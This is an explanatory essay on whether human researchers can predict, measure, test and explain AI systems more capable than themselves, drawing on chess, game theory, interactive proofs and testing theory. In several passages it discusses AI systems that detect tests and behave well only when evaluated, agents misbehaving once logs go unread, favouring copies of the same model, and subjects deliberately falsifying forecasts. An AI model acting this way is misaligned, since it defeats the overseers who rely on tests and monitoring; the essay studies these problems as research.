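# Can Human Social Scientists Study and Understand an AI System Far More Capable Than Themselves?

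## The question, and what would count as understanding

Social scientists study people and institutions by experimenting on them, testing them, questioning them and watching them at work. Since 2019, a growing number of researchers have proposed studying artificial intelligence (AI) systems with the same methods. These methods were mostly developed by researchers studying subjects of roughly their own ability. Some AI systems now outperform the best human experts at certain kinds of intellectual work, and it is unclear how well the methods work when the subject reasons better than the researcher.

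A mathematician was recently in that position. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude then overtook him and supplied key steps. He conceded that he was not yet expert in those parts of the argument and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) describes one such step: Claude suggested that a chain of transformations called theta lifts should have length equal to the square root of X, a quantity in the argument.

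Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language with a program that can check each step of a mathematical argument. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the groups that maintain Lean and its main mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof a day later. Mathematicians therefore have strong reason to believe the result, but Alpöge, who directed the work, cannot yet fully explain why it holds.

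Alpöge was Claude's collaborator and was not studying it. He lacks an explanation of the proof. A social scientist would instead want to know why Claude proposed that length for the chain and what it would have proposed if the problem had been slightly different. Someone could master the proof and still know little about how Claude arrived at it. But the social scientist would start from Alpöge's position, faced with work they could not have produced and can only partly follow.

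In this report, the observer is the human researcher or team, and the subject is the AI system (or person) under study. The question is whether observers can use social science methods to observe, measure, predict and explain a subject that reasons better than they do.

### Four achievements

Understanding comes in degrees, as *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. It also comes in kinds, and much of the disagreement about whether people can understand a superior system comes from running the kinds together. Four of them matter here:

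- Outcome prediction is foreseeing what a subject will achieve.
- Act prediction is foreseeing the particular steps it will take.
- Measurement is putting a figure on an ability or a disposition: what the subject can do, or what it tends to do.
- Explanation is an account of why the subject acted as it did that also says correctly what it would have done in other circumstances.

Each can exist without the others. Imagine four people watching a chess program that is stronger than any human player. A club member who has followed its results knows that it will beat the local champion but can't predict its next move. An engineer with an exact copy of the program can run the copy to predict the next move, without knowing whether the move wins or why the program prefers it. A statistician with ten thousand of its games can report how often it gives up a pawn in the opening but can't predict what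 it will do in a particular game. An annotator studies a finished game and concludes that the program made a puzzling rook move to stop a threat five moves away. She tests this by shifting one enemy pawn to remove the threat, and the program then plays a different move. She has explained the rook move without having predicted it or the result of the game.

Most people relate to chess programs as the club member does. We trust the move because the engine wins, as *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) puts it, and the engine's reasoning does not map onto the concepts human players use.

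The definition of explanation is demanding because almost any single act will fit several plausible stories, and a language model can write such stories about its own acts on request. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) warns that fluency is not transparency, since natural language can make an argument persuasive without making it valid. The annotator's story about the rook counted as an explanation once she had tested it by moving the pawn.

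*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues that explaining a system is worthwhile even for people who can already predict it. A good record does not guarantee that the system will stay accurate in new domains or that it pursues human ends. Confirming either takes a check that does not rely entirely on the systems being examined, and the paper argues that such a check requires human understanding. The Riemann case only partly supports this argument. Lean's checker is independent of Claude, and it accepted the proof without anyone following the whole of it. People did have to understand the statement at the top of the file, because the checker would also have accepted a flawless proof of the wrong statement. At least in mathematics, then, checking something may require much less understanding than following all of it, but few other fields have anything like Lean.

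### Neural networks, language models and agents

A neural network is a program made of many simple arithmetic units joined by connections of different strengths. Training adjusts these strengths over many examples until the outputs are good, and no programmer writes down the resulting rules. A language model is a neural network trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. It answers questions or writes code by producing text piece by piece.

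*AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as an autonomous system that perceives its environment and acts to achieve certain goals. Today an agent is usually a language model with a memory, some tools and a program that lets it act many times in a row. The paper compares the model to a brain, which makes behaviour possible but does not determine what it will be.

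### What "far more capable" can mean

In the narrowest sense, a superhuman system outperforms the best humans in one domain, such as chess, and may be useless at everything else. The broadest sense is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called superintelligence in 2014, an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The statistician I. J. Good had described something similar in 1965, which he called an ultraintelligent machine.

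A system can also surpass humans through speed or number of copies, even if no single copy reasons better than a good specialist. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported that 10,000 agents had worked on it. TechSpot put the number at "as many as" 10,000 and gave the company's figure for the time taken as 88 hours. If all the agents ran throughout, that comes to 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of uninterrupted work. The result was a 166-page manuscript. Two weeks later, mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) said they believed the proof but had gained very little understanding from it.

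These kinds of superiority create different problems for an observer. No one can read a century of work, but social scientists have never read everything their subjects wrote either. They draw samples, and sampling works on ten thousand agents much as it works on ten thousand voters. Superior reasoning is a harder problem, because an observer can study a single step for as long as they like and still not see its purpose.

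### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that there is no single ladder of intelligence, with insects near the bottom, humans some way up and the AI system a number of rungs above. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are very many possible goals and environments, and no principled way to weight them against each other. One index might give a system a score of 3.56, they say, but another, about equally plausible, would give a very different score.

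They replace the ladder with a distinction between familiar and strange intelligence. An intelligence is familiar to the degree that it works as ours does, so familiarity measures similarity to us rather than quality. AI systems are strange because they combine superhuman performance in some domains with subhuman performance in others, and sometimes show both insight and elementary error within the same domain. Other writers call this jagged intelligence.

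Their best illustration is the adversarial example, an image altered so slightly that people see no change, but an image-recognition network gives it an absurd label. Critics took such errors as proof that the networks had learned nothing real. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite 2019 experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that the networks were responding consistently to features of the images that people cannot see. This ought to worry social scientists, who usually start by sorting behaviour into sensible and senseless, because they could mistake regular behaviour for error when they cannot see its cause.

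The argument's weak point is its reliance on abilities being poorly correlated. If the abilities of AI systems rose and fell together, a single scale would lose little information, however arbitrary its weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think the correlations are poor, but they draw mainly on research into animals and on the psychologist Howard Gardner's work on people. How strongly abilities correlate across AI systems is an empirical question. Whatever the answer, their advice to testers is sound, since testers can't infer overall weakness from one bizarre failure or overall strength from a high IQ score.

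The two mathematical results show where systems had passed human experts by the autumn of 2026. They had not done so everywhere. Chilson and Schwitzgebel wrote in February 2026 that AI systems still struggled to interpret everyday visual scenes reliably and to perform feats of manual dexterity. In July, Zhang, Zhang and Sun (2026) still listed shallow visual understanding and a weak grasp of causes among the limits in *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior*. Such lists date quickly, and the strongest systems have already outgrown several of the standard tests. But while such weaknesses last, people studying a superhuman system are not outmatched in every domain, so "far more capable" means little unless the domain is specified.

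### The social scientist's methods, and what they need

Each method asks something of the subject. With human subjects researchers can often take this for granted.

| Method | What the researcher does | What the subject must do for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Changes one condition, holds the rest fixed and compares behaviour | React to that condition, and not to the fact of the experiment |
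| Survey | Puts the same questions to many respondents | Take the questions as the researcher meant them |
| Psychological test | Scores responses to standard tasks | Meet the tasks fresh, and find some of them hard |
| Interview | Questions one subject at length and follows up the answers | Know its own reasons and report them truthfully |
| Fieldwork | Watches the subject in its ordinary setting over time | Act in view, in ways the observer can recognise |
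| Records | Analyses logs, messages and other traces | Leave traces that are complete and legible |

In 2019 Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had people play a repeated cooperation game against either a human or a bot, and told them, truly or falsely, which it was (described in Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026, *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*). The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost that advantage when players believed they faced a bot. Because the researchers varied the partner's real and stated identities independently, they could separate the effect of the bot's behaviour from the effect of people's beliefs about their partner.

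The proposal to apply such methods systematically to machines dates from the same year. In *Machine behaviour*, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) called for a field that would study intelligent machines as a class of actors with their own patterns of behaviour, much as biologists study animals. They observed that the people studying AI systems were mostly the people who had built them, who rarely had training in experimental method or in causal inference from observation. Reading the source code was no substitute for studying behaviour, since even complete code can be a poor guide to what a system will do. They took four questions to ask of any behaviour from the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen: what mechanism produces it, how the individual acquired it, what function it serves and how it evolved. Also in 2019, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell called for social scientists to work on AI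 safety.

Most examples in *Machine behaviour* were systems such as news-ranking algorithms, credit scoring and self-driving cars. These were hard to study because they were opaque, secret and widespread, but few could reason better than the people studying them.

Language models and agents revived the programme. Zhang, Feng and colleagues propose a framework based on systematic observation, interventions that test hypotheses, and interpretation guided by theory. They aim to predict, evaluate and shape what agents do, and leave explaining a model's internals to computer science. Zhang, Zhang and Sun go further towards explanation. They would vary an agent's prompts, roles, objectives and rules to see how its behaviour changes. Patterns that persist probably come from the underlying model, and those that shift from the circumstances. The rule is sensible, but it assumes that the agent treats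 the variations as real changes in its situation. An agent that recognised every variation as a test, and behaved well in all of them, would appear to be good by nature.

The broadest framework so far is *AI Behavioral Science* (2026), which grew out of a workshop in the spring of 2025. Its central tool, taken from economics, uses a system's choices to estimate the objective that it acts as if it were maximising. Suppose a system must choose between 60 dollars for itself with 10 for a partner, and 40 for itself with 50 for the partner. Let *w* be the weight on its own payoff and 1 − *w* the weight on the partner's. If it takes the second option, then 60*w* + 10(1 − *w*) is less than 40*w* + 50(1 − *w*), so *w* is below two-thirds. More choices narrow the range, and the observer can then use the estimate to predict choices not yet seen. The method provides measurement and act prediction, but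 it is expressly not meant to describe how the system decides, and an estimate holds only for the contexts and wordings that produced it.

*AI Behavioral Science* also acknowledges that current systems meet the needs in the table poorly. A model can give different answers to the same question, so each answer is one sample from a distribution, and a study should report how many samples it took. Small changes in wording affect the results. The company that provides a model can change it between tests without telling anyone, so every finding describes the model as it was on the date of the test. One model may contain several behavioural profiles. For example, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model further on a single narrow task and found that its answers to unrelated questions became broadly harmful. A system may also behave differently when it infers that someone is evaluating it, and it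 may have been trained on the literature the tests come from.

Some of these problems are easy to fix. An observer can easily repeat a test on a machine and try hundreds of wordings, while a human subject would tolerate only a few. The last two problems look harder to fix, because a more capable system is likely to be better at spotting a test and at working out what the tester hopes to find.

What an observer can learn from fieldwork and records also depends on the observer's own competence. A fieldworker who knew no number theory, sitting beside Alpöge in November, could have written down that Claude proposed a chain of length √X, but could not have told from the notes that this line was more important than the ones around it.

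## Predicting an agent that reasons better than its observer

An observer who can't tell which of a subject's steps mattered will struggle to predict the next one. A well-known argument goes further, holding that nobody can foresee all the steps of a better reasoner. It began as a problem for novelists. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge proposed a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence, and his editor, John Campbell, replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge came to think that every author who imagines a mind greater than their own has the same problem.

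### Why the moves are hard to foresee

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, helped turn Vinge's remark into an argument about machines. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site he contributed to, uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. Anyone who could predict every move Deep Blue would make could play as well as Deep Blue by making the move they expected from it in each position. Nobody on the programming team could play that well, so nobody on the team could predict all its moves.

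This reasoning is sound, but Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits it to domains too complicated for perfect play and to people predicting without a machine's help. Most adults already know the best moves in noughts and crosses, so no machine can find better ones. A reader objects in a comment under the entry that a person could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper, given enough time. That is true, and with a copy of the program and a computer, the work would take no longer than the game. But the person is then consulting the program, like the engineer with the exact copy in the previous section, and learns what it will do without learning why.

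Researchers can copy an AI system, which they cannot do with a person. To predict what the original will do, however, the copy must receive exactly the same inputs, including any random numbers, and an agent at work gets its inputs from a world that nobody can copy.

The argument shows only that the observer can't predict every move, so they may still predict many. If a player takes Deep Blue's queen and Deep Blue can take back, a beginner will foresee the reply. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan built a statistical model that accounts for some moves being easier to predict than others. The model, described in *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine*, gives each possible move a probability that depends on the player's rating and on how the move's value compares with the alternatives. In the model, matching one of many nearly equal moves counts for much more than matching a clearly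 best one. An observer might therefore predict most of a superior player's moves and still lose every game because of the few they miss. Unpredictability isn't a sign of strength either, since a beginner's blunders are also hard to foresee.

Unpredictability is also confined to a domain. Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board, because the program can only make moves in the game. Observers can confidently rule out much less when an agent can send messages and run code.

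### Results without moves

Results are easier to predict than moves. In chess, the forecast is a matter of arithmetic. Players earn Elo ratings from their past results, and if one player's rating exceeds another's by *d* points, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal players expect 0.5 each. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives about 0.91. With a lead of 800, the exponent is −2, so E is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The stronger player should collect roughly 99 points from 100 games. Someone who doesn't know how a knight moves can do this calculation, and it won't tell them a single move.

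All the information in this forecast comes from the record, so it needs a history of results under similar conditions.

Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a friend driving a visitor to the airport in a city unfamiliar to the visitor. The visitor can't predict a single turn but is confident of arriving, because they believe the friend wants them to catch the flight, can plan well enough to get there and knows the roads. A friend who lived across town would take entirely different turns but still reach the airport.

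Readers of the essay doubted that this was remarkable. One compared the driver to a thermostat set to 20°C. It is easy to predict how warm the room will be but hard to predict when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The heating has to vary with these conditions to keep the temperature constant. Another reader gave the example of pinball, where the ball's path is too hard to calculate but everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom.

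An Arbital thought experiment shows why the pinball comparison fails. An observer assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves, turn by turn. Even an observer who knows nothing can do this without bias, by giving each of twenty legal moves a probability of 5%. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to the observer's probabilities. The observer has exactly the same expectations about either player's next move, yet expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. The odds at each bounce are enough to work out where a pinball will finish, but to predict how a game against Deep Blue will end, the observer also has to know that Deep Blue is trying to win.

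A move the observer thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue made it, but if Deep Blue made it, the observer has probably missed something, because Deep Blue preferred that move to all the ones the observer thought better. A social scientist could likewise treat a puzzling act by a highly competent subject as a clue that they have missed something about the situation. But this only works if the subject has a record of competence. AI systems can perform brilliantly and make elementary errors in the same domain, so a puzzling act may also be a mistake.

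### Predicting from goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had already described the method behind the airport forecast in *Intentional Systems* (1971), which sets out three ways of predicting a chess computer's moves. An observer taking the physical stance uses the laws of nature to work out how the machine's electrical state will change. An observer taking the design stance uses knowledge of the program and assumes that each part does its job. An observer taking the intentional stance asks which move would be the most rational, given the computer's goals, the rules of the game and the information it has, and predicts that move without examining the circuits or the code.

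Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the program, so the only practical method left was to treat them as rational opponents. He claimed only that attributing beliefs and desires to the computers produced useful predictions, not that they really had any.

He acknowledged that such predictions can fail for several reasons. The observer may not know the computer's goals or what information it has. There may be no single best move, or the observer may be worse than the computer at finding it, which is Vinge's difficulty. This last problem weakens act prediction but not outcome prediction, because an observer who can't find the best move can still expect the computer to achieve its goal. Not knowing the computer's goals weakens both. A passenger who is wrong about where the driver wants to go will also be wrong about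 where the car ends up, and a more skilled driver makes this error more certain.

The rules of chess define winning, so an observer can assume what a player is trying to do. For creatures on another planet, Dennett would have relied on natural selection, since whatever survives must be fairly good at surviving. Training is a weaker basis for inferring an AI system's goals, because it rewards certain outputs, and a system might produce those outputs in pursuit of any of several goals.

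The obvious remedy is to infer the agent's goals from its behaviour, although the same behaviour can fit many goals. Arbital suggests that if there is a compact way to describe what an agent's past actions have brought about, the observer can treat that as its goal and expect more of the same. The economists' method of estimating a system's objective from its choices, described in the previous section, is a formal version of this idea. But a friend who has driven someone to the airport ten times may want to help, or may like the cheap petrol next to the terminal. The ten trips fit both motives, which would lead to different behaviour only if something changed, such as the petrol station closing. Researchers canDistinguish between possible goals by changing one condition at a time, provided that the subject doesn't recognise the change as a test.

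Dennett observed that when an everyday prediction about someone fails, people first revise their view of what the person knew or wanted, and question the person's rationality only later. An observer who doesn't know the subject's goals to begin with can explain away any failed forecast by revising their guess about those goals. The revised guess is useful only if the observer writes it down and uses it to predict what the subject will do next.

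An observer who doesn't know an agent's goal can still understand some of what it does. Arbital argues that a person looking at a vast alien machine might recognise that a superconducting cable carries power efficiently without any idea of what the power was for. Some steps are useful for many different goals, so an observer may be surer of an agent's methods than of its purpose. This helps only modestly with predicting outcomes, because an observer can know that an agent will want electricity without knowing what it will do with it.

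### Subjects that want the forecast to fail

So far the subject has ignored its observer, but in Arthur Conan Doyle's story "The Final Problem", retold in Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes*, the subject can't ignore his. Holmes leaves London's Victoria station on a train to Dover just as Professor Moriarty arrives, so Moriarty hires a motorised carriage and follows. The train stops at Canterbury on the way, and if both men get out at the same station, Moriarty will kill Holmes. Moriarty expects Holmes to go to Dover, Holmes foresees this and plans to get out at Canterbury, Moriarty foresees that too, and so on. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern used the story to argue that perfect foresight on both sides leads to an endless chain of second-guessing.

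In 1944, Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann proposed a solution in which each man chooses at random, with calculated probabilities. They set the value to Moriarty at 100 if he catches Holmes, −50 if Holmes gets away at Dover, from where he can leave the country, and 0 if Holmes gets off at Canterbury while Moriarty goes on to Dover. Let *q* be the probability that Holmes goes to Dover. Moriarty then averages 100*q* by going to Dover and 100(1 − *q*) − 50*q* by stopping at Canterbury. Holmes is safest when these averages are equal, at *q* = 0.4, because Moriarty then gains nothing by favoring either station. By the same reasoning, Moriarty should go to Dover with probability 0.6. The chance that they meet is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%.

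Moriarty can know the figure of 0.4 exactly and still not know which station to choose today. An observer of a subject that plays this way can forecast how often it will take each action over many rounds, but not what it will do in any one round. Those frequencies are fairly reliable, because the subject's opponent could exploit any departure from them.

The philosopher Michael Scriven argued in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) that a person could defeat prediction without choosing at random. He imagined someone whose strongest wish is to falsify whatever an observer predicts about their next choice. This person knows everything the observer knows and has time to work out what follows from it. Suppose the observer's information implies that the person will choose option A. The person does the same calculation, sees that the observer will predict A, and chooses something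 else, so the prediction is false. True information can't imply a false prediction, so if all the observer's information was true, it can't have implied any prediction. Reversing the prediction doesn't help, because the person can work out the reversal too.

Scriven held that the choice still has causes and that, once it is made, someone could in principle explain it exactly. If he is right, an observer may be able to explain an act that they could not have predicted.

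But Scriven may be wrong. Lewis and Richardson pointed out in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* that his proof assumes both sides can finish their calculations. The observer has to work out what the subject will do, which includes the subject's attempt to work out what the observer will predict. The more one side calculates, the more the other has to. Suppose each needs one hour more than the other has. If the subject has ten hours, the observer needs eleven, but against an observer with eleven hours the subject needs twelve, so they can't both finish. If the observer finishes and the subject doesn't, the prediction is correct. Otherwise the observer has to guess.

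Scriven needed one subject that could evade every possible observer. For any given observer, some subject could evade it, but another observer with enough computing power could predict that subject. Lewis and Richardson argue that giving the subject unlimited time doesn't solve this, because two opponents with unlimited time would calculate forever without ever acting.

Their reply refutes the claim that some choices are unpredictable in principle, but it makes prediction a contest over computing power, which a far more capable subject may well win against a human observer. *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, a talk about programs that try to predict or evade each other, describes experiments in which programs gained memory when they won and lost it when they lost. Over a broad range of settings, one program ended up with all the memory. The rule that winners gain memory largely explains that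 result, so the experiments are weak evidence about contests with other rules.

Human observers have other advantages. A subject can reliably falsify a prediction only if it wants to and knows what the observer knows. Researchers can keep their data secret, although Scriven warns that acting on secret knowledge tends to reveal it, so they should save it for when a great deal is at stake. They can also run a saved copy of an AI system on the input the original is about to receive. To do the opposite of its copy, the original must first work out what the copy will choose, and the copy is stuck on the same problem. Both will do the same thing when time runs out, unless one has information or random numbers that the other lacks.

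### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Most subjects don't care whether a forecast is right, but they may still react to it. Suppose that each morning a city publishes a forecast *p* of the share of drivers who will use a bridge. Drivers dislike queues, so fewer of them come when the forecast is higher, and the share that actually uses the bridge is 0.8 − 0.5*p*. If the city publishes 0.8, the actual share is only 0.4. If it then publishes 0.4, the share rises to 0.6, so every correction seems to produce a new error.

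The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a correct public forecast can still exist. The city needs a forecast that stays correct after drivers respond to it, so it solves *p* = 0.8 − 0.5*p* and gets *p* ≈ 0.533. If the city announces 53.3%, 53.3% of drivers use the bridge. Mathematicians call such a number a fixed point. One always exists if the response is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in behaviour.

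Herbert Simon applied the same idea to elections, and Scriven objected that voters' response might well change abruptly at 50%, where the forecast switches from one winner to the other. Suppose a candidate would get 55% of the vote, but would lose 10 points because some supporters desert if a forecast shows the candidate winning. Any forecast above 50% then produces a vote of 45%, and any other forecast produces 55%, so no forecast comes true. If the candidate lost only 3 points, a forecast of 52% would be correct.

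A subject determined to falsify every forecast of a single choice goes right when told "left" and left when told "right". Its response jumps from one option to the other, so there is no fixed point, a forecast that comes true even after the subject hears it. Falsifying every forecast of its long-run behaviour is harder than Scriven thought. His rule was to do something 100 − *r* per cent of the time when the forecast was *r* per cent, which has a fixed point at 50%. To defeat that forecast as well, the subject would need a different rule, such as choosing left 60% of the time when told 50%. A subject with no other aim could adopt such a rule, but one that also wants to achieve something, as Holmes does, would often achieve less by doing so.

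To publish a correct forecast, a forecaster has to know how people will respond to it. Pollsters can only estimate this, since an electorate votes once. Researchers studying an AI system could measure it by showing different forecasts to different copies of the system and recording what each copy does. They could also keep the forecast secret, which is simpler.

Keeping a forecast secret stops helping once someone acts on it. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticized governments' use of past statistical patterns to predict the effects of new policies, because those patterns came from people responding to the old policies. When the policy changes, people adjust, and the pattern may disappear. A tax office might find that people who claim a certain deduction almost never cheat, and stop auditing them. The finding was correct while the audits lasted. In the same way, a company might observe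 that its AI agents never misuse a database while staff read the access logs, and conclude that nobody needs to read the logs.

The taxpayers want to pay less tax, and the new rule changes the best way to do so. Nobody in these examples is trying to make a forecast fail. Lucas's remedy was to base predictions on whatever stays the same when the policy changes, above all people's aims and the constraints they face. To apply this remedy to an AI system, observers would first have to establish what it wants, whereas economists can often guess that people want more money.

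### Limits that the subject shares

Some obstacles to prediction are the same for the observer and the agent, however well the agent reasons. Even the best reasoner has only a 50% chance of correctly calling a fair coin toss, and can't see a card that is face down.

Chaos is another such limit. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties about the present state grow exponentially. AI Impacts, a research organisation, calculated that in pinball the uncertainty about the ball's position grows roughly fivefold each time the ball hits a round bumper. After twelve bounces, an error the size of an atom has become as large as a bumper, so nobody can predict the ball's path beyond that point.

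Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that chaos limits what even superior minds can predict, because errors multiply and better measurement gives rapidly diminishing returns. In the pinball example, measuring the ball's position a million times more precisely makes fewer than nine extra bounces predictable. An observer who can locate the ball to a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces, and no intelligence can predict more than about twelve. Weather forecasts are similarly limited, and after about ten days simulations do worse than the historical averages for the place and season. Averages often remain predictable when particular events are not, though in some chaotic systems the averages also shift unpredictably.

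They think chaos in the human brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable to anyone, though they admit that the extent of its effect is unsettled. If they are right, a superhuman system would have trouble predicting what its observers will do, and Scriven's contrary subject would find it harder to reconstruct its observers' predictions.

These limits also make the observer's forecasts of the agent's success less reliable. In chess, an 800-point rating lead almost guarantees a good score because little besides skill affects the result. In a business venture or an election campaign, chance and hidden information can ruin the better plan, so it is much riskier to predict that the more capable agent will get what it wants.

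Still, an agent can sometimes control what it can't predict. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C without forecasting the weather, because it measures the temperature and corrects the error. A good pinball player does something similar with the flippers. Chaos therefore restricts a superior subject most when it has to commit to a plan in advance, and much less when it can watch the results and adjust.

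## Checking a stronger system's answers and testing for its abilities

An observer who can't predict a stronger system's answer may still be able to check it afterwards. In 1985 the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the interactive proof, in which a checker with limited computing power questions a prover who has unlimited computing power and may be lying. The method works if an honest prover can convince the checker of any true claim and no prover has more than a tiny chance of convincing the checker of a false one.

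### The colour-blind checker

Suppose the checker is colour-blind, and the prover claims that two otherwise identical balls are different colours. The checker holds up one ball in each hand, hides them behind their back and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. The checker then shows the balls again and asks the prover whether they were swapped. A prover who sees the colours can always answer correctly, but one who can't tell the balls apart has to guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is (1/2)^20, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the checker has very good reason to believe the prover, despite still being unable to see any difference between the balls.

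Strictly speaking, the checker has learned only that the prover can tell the balls apart. A colour-blind prover could also pass if one ball had a scratch that the checker overlooked.

The same trick works on calculations too long for the checker to do. Suppose the prover claims that the values of *x* + 2*y* + *xy* add up to 7 when *x* and *y* are each set to 0 or 1 in every combination. The values are 0, 1, 2 and 4, so the claim is true. Two variables are easy to check by hand, but a formula with 100 variables has about 10^30 combinations. The checker therefore asks the prover to add up over *y* only and leave *x* open. The correct answer is 3*x* + 2, which gives 2 when *x* is 0 and 5 when *x* is 1, for the claimed total of 7. The checker then picks a value for *x* at random from a million numbers, say 10, and compares the prover's expression with the original formula. The prover's expression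 gives 32. The original formula gives 10 when *y* is 0 and 22 when *y* is 1, which also add up to 32.

A prover who had claimed a total of 8 would have needed a different expression, such as 3*x* + 2.5. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false expression matches the true one for at most one of the million numbers, and the checker almost certainly catches the lie. With more variables, the checker repeats the step for each one. Every extra variable doubles the number of combinations but adds only one round of questions.

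Adi Shamir built on this technique to prove a theorem known as IP = PSPACE. It says that a checker with modest computing power can verify the answer to any yes-or-no question that a computer could settle using a modest amount of memory, however long the computer took. ("Modest" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.) These are the only questions that interactive proofs can handle. One such question is whether the player to move can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. The checker could become virtually certain that the position is a win without being able to find the winning moves.

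### Questions exact enough to check

The theorem applies only to questions specified exactly enough for a computation to settle them. Some questions in social science qualify, such as how many of a million messages between AI agents contain a certain password. The question of how many contain threats becomes exact only once someone writes a rule for what counts as a threat, and that rule may be a bad one.

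More questions qualify when the subject is an AI system, because the subject is itself a program. An observer with a copy of the model can change the supplier named in the prompt, rerun the model with the same random numbers, and see what it would have answered. It is an equally exact question whether any prompt of under a thousand words would make the model reply with the password, but there are too many prompts to try. Shamir's theorem implies that a powerful enough prover could convince a human checker with an ordinary computer that no such prompt exists. It doesn't imply that anyone could build that prover, whose work might take longer than the age of the universe.

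Motive is much harder to specify. Suppose a purchasing agent picks one supplier over another, and an observer wants to know whether the reason was price or that a copy of the same model handles that supplier's sales. The observer could define price as the motive if the agent would have switched suppliers had the prices been reversed. This definition is precise, and the observer can test it by running copies of the agent with the prices reversed. But an agent that switches might still favour the supplier that uses the same model whenever prices are close, or might consider price only because it expects an audit. The observer has to think of each possibility and test for it separately. An interactive proof could certify the result of every test, but it could not certify that the tests capture what the observer meant by motive.

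Researchers have tried to handle inexact questions by having two systems debate in front of a human judge, but this method lacks the mathematical guarantee.

### What a failed test can't show

The ball game also shows a limit on testing. Twenty correct answers show that the prover can tell the balls apart, but a mix of right and wrong answers doesn't show that the prover can't, because the prover may have chosen to guess. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, October 2026), a single-author preprint, develops this asymmetry into a general theory of testing.

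The theory represents an agent by what it can tell apart. It sorts everything an observer might show the agent into groups, putting two items in the same group whenever the agent can't distinguish them. These groups form the agent's partition. A simplified version of Mahran's example has four items, each a worked solution to a problem. The reasoning is valid (V) or flawed (F), and the final answer is 3 or 8. The observer reads only the final answer.

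| Agent | Its groups | Can it pass the observer's test? |
|---|---|---|
| Observer, who reads only answers | {V3, F3} {V8, F8} | |
| Subject that reads everything | {V3} {F3} {V8} {F8} | Yes |
| Subject that reads only answers | {V3, F3} {V8, F8} | Yes |
| Subject that reads the reasoning but mistakes 8 for 3 | {V3, V8} {F3, F8} | No |

In the test, the observer sends a solution and accepts any reply that looks the same to them. If they send F3, they accept F3 or V3. The subject that mistakes 8 for 3 can't pass, because it can't tell V3 from V8 and so must give the same reply to both. That reply has only one final answer, so the observer rejects it in at least one of the two cases.

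The subject that reads everything can pass by sending V3 whenever the answer is 3 and V8 whenever it is 8. The subject that reads only answers can send exactly the same replies, so the observer cannot tell from their behaviour which of them noticed the flawed reasoning.

In general, if each of the subject's groups lies inside one of the observer's groups, the subject can work out what the observer sees and respond to that alone. If the subject groups together two items that the observer separates, it must give both the same reply where the observer expects different ones, so it fails. Passing a behavioural test therefore shows that the subject draws every distinction the observer draws, but not how many more it draws. Failing shows that the subject misses at least one of those distinctions, but only if it was trying to pass.

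Observers can still confirm abilities that they lack, as long as they have another way of knowing the right answer. In the ball game, the checker couldn't see the difference between the balls, but could mark the answers because they knew whether they had swapped them. Similarly, someone with no ear for poetry can test whether a system can tell two poets apart by giving it unpublished poems and keeping a list of who wrote which. When the questions are beyond any human expert and observers have no other way of knowing the answers, they can't test the system's ability any further.

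Mahran's proofs rest on idealised assumptions. The first is that each reply depends only on the current item, not on memory of earlier ones, which excludes most agents now in use. The second is that any two items are either distinguishable or not, whereas real perception comes in degrees. The third is that the observer tries every item, which is impossible in practice, so an observer might miss a real shortfall. Random replies are a smaller problem, because a subject that can't distinguish two items has at most a one-in-four chance of passing on both by luck, and at most one in 1,024 if the observer tests each item five times.

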